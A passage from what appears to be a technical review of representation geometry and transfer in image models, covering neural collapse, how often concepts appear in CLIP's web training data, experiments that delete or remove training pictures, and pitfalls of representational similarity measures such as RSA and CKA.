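| RegNet Y (1.6GF), v1 | 11.06 | 0.933 | 78.0 | 87.5 | 42.8 | 8 |
| RegNet Y (1.6GF), v2 | 8.60 | 0.909 | 80.9 | 79.5 | 25.9 | |
| Wide ResNet-50, v1 | 9.19 | 0.914 | 78.5 | 81.1 | 27.6 | 8 |
| Wide ResNet-50, v2 | 10.59 | 0.925 | 81.6 | 82.3 | 28.0 | |
| ViT-H/14, v1 | 9.89 | 0.946 | 85.7 | 99.6 | 46.9 | 1 |
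| ViT-H/14, v2 | 8.32 | 0.907 | 88.6 | 99.6 | 55.2 | |

For 14 of the architectures, both measures differed clearly and in the same direction. That gave 126 predictions, of which 92 (73%) were correct. Choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time.

The second figure is a weak baseline. The measures favoured v1 for 13 of the 14 architectures, and the published results imply that choosing v1 every time would have been right in 85 of the 126 cases, or 67%. The measures' whole advantage over that rule comes from one architecture, Wide ResNet-50. Other geometric measures, alone or in pairs, were right 62% to 76% of the time. Eight of the 14 architectures are closely related RegNets, so they are far from independent tests. The survey gives good evidence that higher ImageNet accuracy can come with worse performance on new classes, and weaker evidence that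 the two measures can identify when it does.

The differences also mattered less once the encoder could change. When Chou and colleagues trained whole networks on flowers or cars, the two sets of weights eventually performed about equally well, although v1 sometimes learned faster.

### When classes shrink to points

These results seem to conflict with neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. Late in the training of many classifiers, the representations of each class's pictures gather more and more tightly around their class mean, and the class means move as far apart as they can. In the limit, every pair of means is equally far apart. With ten classes, the cosine between any two of them, measured from their common centre, is −1/9. A fully collapsed network would therefore place dogs no nearer to wolves than to trucks, and its class means would hold no information about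 which classes are related.

One might expect such a network to be useless for new classes, yet Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, argue that collapse explains why transfer works. They measure it for a pair of classes as

V = (variance of class 1 + variance of class 2) / (2 × squared distance between the class means)

V is 0.01 if the typical distance of a picture from its class mean is a tenth of the distance between the means. When V is small, a few labelled pictures are enough to locate a new class. With two classes and n labelled pictures of each, a classifier that picks the nearest class mean has an error of at most 16V(1 + 1/n), which is 19% for V = 0.01 and n = 5. If the pictures in each class are spread equally in all directions around their mean and the representation has 100 dimensions, the bound falls to about 3%.

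The main theorem treats whole classes as if they were examples. If the training classes and the new classes are random draws from one population, the expected V for two new classes is at most the average V for the training classes plus terms that shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of training classes. These terms are about ten times smaller with 1,000 classes than with ten. *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review, also stresses that the result needs many training classes and many examples of each.

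The theorem also requires the encoder to keep the means of every two classes in the population at least some minimum distance apart, including classes it has never seen. This condition is harder to accept, because nothing in the training data can rule out an encoder that gives two unseen classes, such as bulldogs and boxers, the same mean. Galanti and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the condition holds.

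They trained networks on between five and 60 classes and tested them on sets of five new ones. On miniImageNet, accuracy was 58% with one labelled picture of each new class and 72% with five (guessing would give 20%). As the number of training classes increased, the new classes formed tighter clusters and accuracy rose, but the training classes collapsed less because the task was harder. So among these networks, those with the most collapsed training classes were the worst at separating new classes, as Chou and colleagues also found.

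The two findings are compatible if one distinguishes the collapse of training classes from the collapse of new ones. New classes are always easier to learn from a few examples when they form tight clusters. Tight clusters of training classes are a good sign only if the network had to learn features that also serve the new classes, which is likely when the training classes are numerous and of the same kind as the new ones. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, too few for the theorem to guarantee much. ImageNet has 1,000, but aircraft models and skin lesions are not random draws from the same population. In those cases, a network can collapse its training classes by discarding variation needed to tell the new classes apart.

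Neither finding applies to bulldogs without labels. Galanti and colleagues prove that a new breed should form a tight cluster, but their result would hold even if that cluster lay among the cats rather than the other dogs.

### How often a class appears in web data

Surveys of training data show more directly which classes the data covered. Researchers also call it "zero-shot" recognition when CLIP names classes without a labelled training set, although its web data may have contained those classes many times.

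In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, appeared in five collections of captioned pictures. The concepts came from 27 standard tests, and the collections ranged from three million to 400 million picture-caption pairs. A pair counted only if the caption named the concept and an image-tagging program also found it in the picture. The researchers then compared these counts with the performance of ten CLIP models and 24 image generators.

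Performance rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of pictures of a concept in the training data. If going from 100 pictures to 1,000 adds ten points of accuracy, gaining another ten requires 10,000 pictures in total, and ten more after that requires 100,000. The same pattern appeared in classification, in matching pictures with captions and in image generation. It also held for models trained on 30 million artificial pictures with a different mixture of concepts.

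More than two-thirds of the concepts were almost absent relative to the size of the training datasets, and largely the same ones were rare in every dataset. Udandarao and colleagues gathered new pictures of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, and tested 40 CLIP models on them. Accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, though the gap was smaller for larger models.

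This is strong evidence against describing CLIP's results as recognition of unseen classes, but weaker evidence about how well a model would recognise a class that really is unseen. The line can't be extended to a class with no pictures, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Rare concepts may also be harder for reasons other than rarity. For example, a tropical kingbird looks much like other kingbirds, whereas many common concepts look like nothing else in the test.

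The published trends also average over concepts of similar frequency. A model might do better on a rare bird than the bird's frequency predicts, because it has seen thousands of similar birds, and do worse on an equally rare tool. A theory based on nearness would predict this difference, but the averages would hide it.

### Removing the pictures most like the test

If performance on a class depends on how often the class appears in the training data, removing the most relevant training pictures should greatly reduce it. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tried this with 200 million web pictures plus ImageNet's training set. One of their tests was ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketches of ImageNet's classes. CLIP does well on it, but classifiers trained only on ImageNet do badly.

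The researchers measured the similarity of two pictures by the cosine between their representations in an existing CLIP model. By this measure, pictures closer to the training data were more likely to be recognised. The original CLIP recognised 35% of the sketches with no close match in the web data and up to 69% of those with a duplicate there.

For every test sketch, the researchers found the most similar picture in ImageNet and deleted any web pictures that were even more similar to the sketch. The remaining web data were no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet was. They deleted 8.3 million pictures in all, about 4% of the total, and trained a new CLIP model on the rest.

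Deleting near-duplicates of the test pictures from CLIP's training data lowered its accuracy on sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. A classifier trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy as CLIP on ordinary photographs, would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, the same procedure lowered CLIP's accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. The near-duplicates therefore accounted for only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

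The two surveys seem to conflict because they counted different things. Udandarao and colleagues, who found that a class needs ever more examples for accuracy to keep improving, counted dogs in any style. In the other survey, accuracy hardly fell when the closest examples were deleted, but these were only the pictures that resembled a particular sketch of a dog in both content and style. Photographs of dogs and sketches of other animals stayed in the training data. In the terms of the first section, the deletions reduced coverage of certain combinations of content and style but left each well covered on its own.

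Udandarao and colleagues confirmed that the results are compatible. They deleted the 50 million images most similar to their tests from the same web collection and trained CLIP on the remaining 150 million. Accuracy dropped substantially but still rose linearly with the logarithm of a concept's frequency.

### Removing a whole style

The deletion experiment left open whether the remaining sketches had made the difference. A partly overlapping team, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), answered this in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* by removing the whole style. They labelled 19,000 web pictures by hand as natural images, renditions or ambiguous, and used most of these to train classifiers that could sort the rest. At least 6.4% of the pictures left after the earlier deletions, more than 11 million, were renditions.

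They then built a collection of 57 million pictures that the classifier labelled with high confidence as natural images, meaning photographs and realistic computer graphics. They also removed wrongly sorted pictures from the tests. The table shows the percentage accuracy, averaged over several tests, of CLIP models trained on this collection or on one of two others of the same size.

| Training pictures | Natural images | Renditions |
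|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| The same, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training data contained none. Replacing some of the filtered collection's pictures restored the lost accuracy with almost no loss on natural images (second row), so the drop was not simply the result of a poorer collection. Between four million and 57 million training pictures, the models trained without renditions stayed at roughly 40% of the others' accuracy on most rendition tests.

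Still, 17.8% is far better than guessing among hundreds of classes, so the model transferred something to a style that was almost entirely absent from its training. Models trained on more natural images also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training gives only the illusion of generalising to new styles. Their results support the weak form of the coverage claim for styles. A model still performs reasonably well when the sketches most like the test images are removed from its training data, but much less well when all sketches are removed. The experiment can't show that seeing a class and a style separately is enough, because the added renditions included the test classes as well as other things. Kempf and colleagues tested this in 2025 by withholding particular classes in one style, and found partial success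 on sketches and almost none on doodles.

### When different systems look alike

Many of these studies depend on a score for how similar two pictures, layers or models are, and such scores can be misleading. Neuroscientists developed a popular one, representational similarity analysis (RSA), to compare brains with one another and with computer models. Researchers show the same pictures to two systems and measure how far apart each pair of pictures lies within each system. The RSA score is the correlation between the two lists of distances, so RSA, like CKA, compares patterns of similarity.

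*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) describes how unrelated systems can get a high similarity score. In one example, the first system represents only how objects reflect light and the second represents only their shape.

| Object | Shininess (first system) | Roundness (second system) |
|---|---|---|
| Balloon | 9 | 8 |
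| Light bulb | 8 | 9 |
| Dog | 2 | 1 |
| Horse | 1 | 2 |
| Tennis ball | 1 | 9 |
| Knife | 9 | 1 |

On the first four objects, the RSA and CKA scores are both 0.92. The systems have nothing in common, but they score high because the shiny objects in this set happen to be the round ones. Dujmović and colleagues call this the mimic effect. They call the scores' dependence on the choice of test objects the modulation effect. For example, replacing the light bulb and the horse with the tennis ball and the knife lowers the RSA score to −0.47 and the CKA score to 0.02, although neither system has changed.

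The two systems also treat an unseen class differently. The first places a tennis ball beside the dog and the horse, while the second places it beside the balloon and the light bulb. Someone who had compared the systems on the first four objects would have expected them to treat the ball alike.

The effect also occurs in real networks. Dujmović and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and another on pictures in which the position of a single added pixel indicated the class. They chose the ten positions so that the distances between them mirrored the distances between classes in the first network. The second network classified pictures perfectly with the pixel and was near chance without it, so it had learned nothing useful about animals or vehicles. On pictures with the pixel, its RSA score with the ordinary network was about as high as the score between two ordinary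 networks. The score was much lower when the positions did not mirror those distances.

They repeated this with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques, using a small patch instead of a pixel. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the monkeys' brain activity as well as a network trained on ImageNet did.

Dujmović and colleagues argue that natural categories produce a similar arrangement without anyone manipulating the pixels. Dogs resemble cats more than they resemble aeroplanes in shape, colour and texture, so a system that uses only one of these features will have roughly the same pattern of distances as a system that uses another. Tests that include both animals and vehicles are therefore especially likely to make different systems look alike. This problem affects any argument that infers shared computation from similar scores, including the CKA-based arguments in earlier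 sections, but not experiments that alter a representation and observe the result.

### How well the measures tell models apart

A measure can be open to this error and still be sensitive to real differences. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, tested whether four common measures could sort 35 image models into six families, defined by architecture and by whether training had used labels. Apart from RSA, the measures all try to turn one model's representations into the other's and score how well this works. They differ in what they allow:

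- Soft matching pairs up individual neurons, and may divide one neuron's match among several others.
- Procrustes alignment rotates or reflects the whole representation.
- Linear predictivity uses any weighted sums, so it can also stretch and squash.

In the table, d′ is the average similarity within families minus the average similarity between families, divided by the typical spread of the scores. The last column is the chance that two models from the same family get a higher score than two from different families, and a value of 0.5 means the measure doesn't distinguish the two cases.

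| Measure | d′ | Chance of ranking correctly |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 | 0.93 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 | 0.90 |
| Procrustes alignment | 3.03 | 0.90 |
| Linear predictivity | 2.02 | 0.81 |

Among the three measures that fit one model to another, those that allowed a freer fit were worse at separating the families. With enough freedom, almost any good image model can reproduce much of another. RSA did best overall, even though a single pixel can make its results misleading. The two results are consistent because the models in this survey all processed ordinary photographs and none had learned from planted clues.

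Wu and colleagues point out that their test assumes models from the same family should be similar and models from different families should not. Two architectures may learn the same representation, and a measure that correctly detected this would score lower on the test. The comparison also left out CKA.

The measure also determines which sense of "similar representations" a high score supports. Procrustes allows rotation, which changes neither the distances between classes nor the angles between their differences, so a perfect score means that nearness and parallelism are the same in both models. Linear predictivity also allows stretching, which keeps parallel differences parallel but can change which classes are nearest to each other. Even with perfect linear predictivity, a bulldog could be closer to a Brittany in one model and to a Persian cat in the other.
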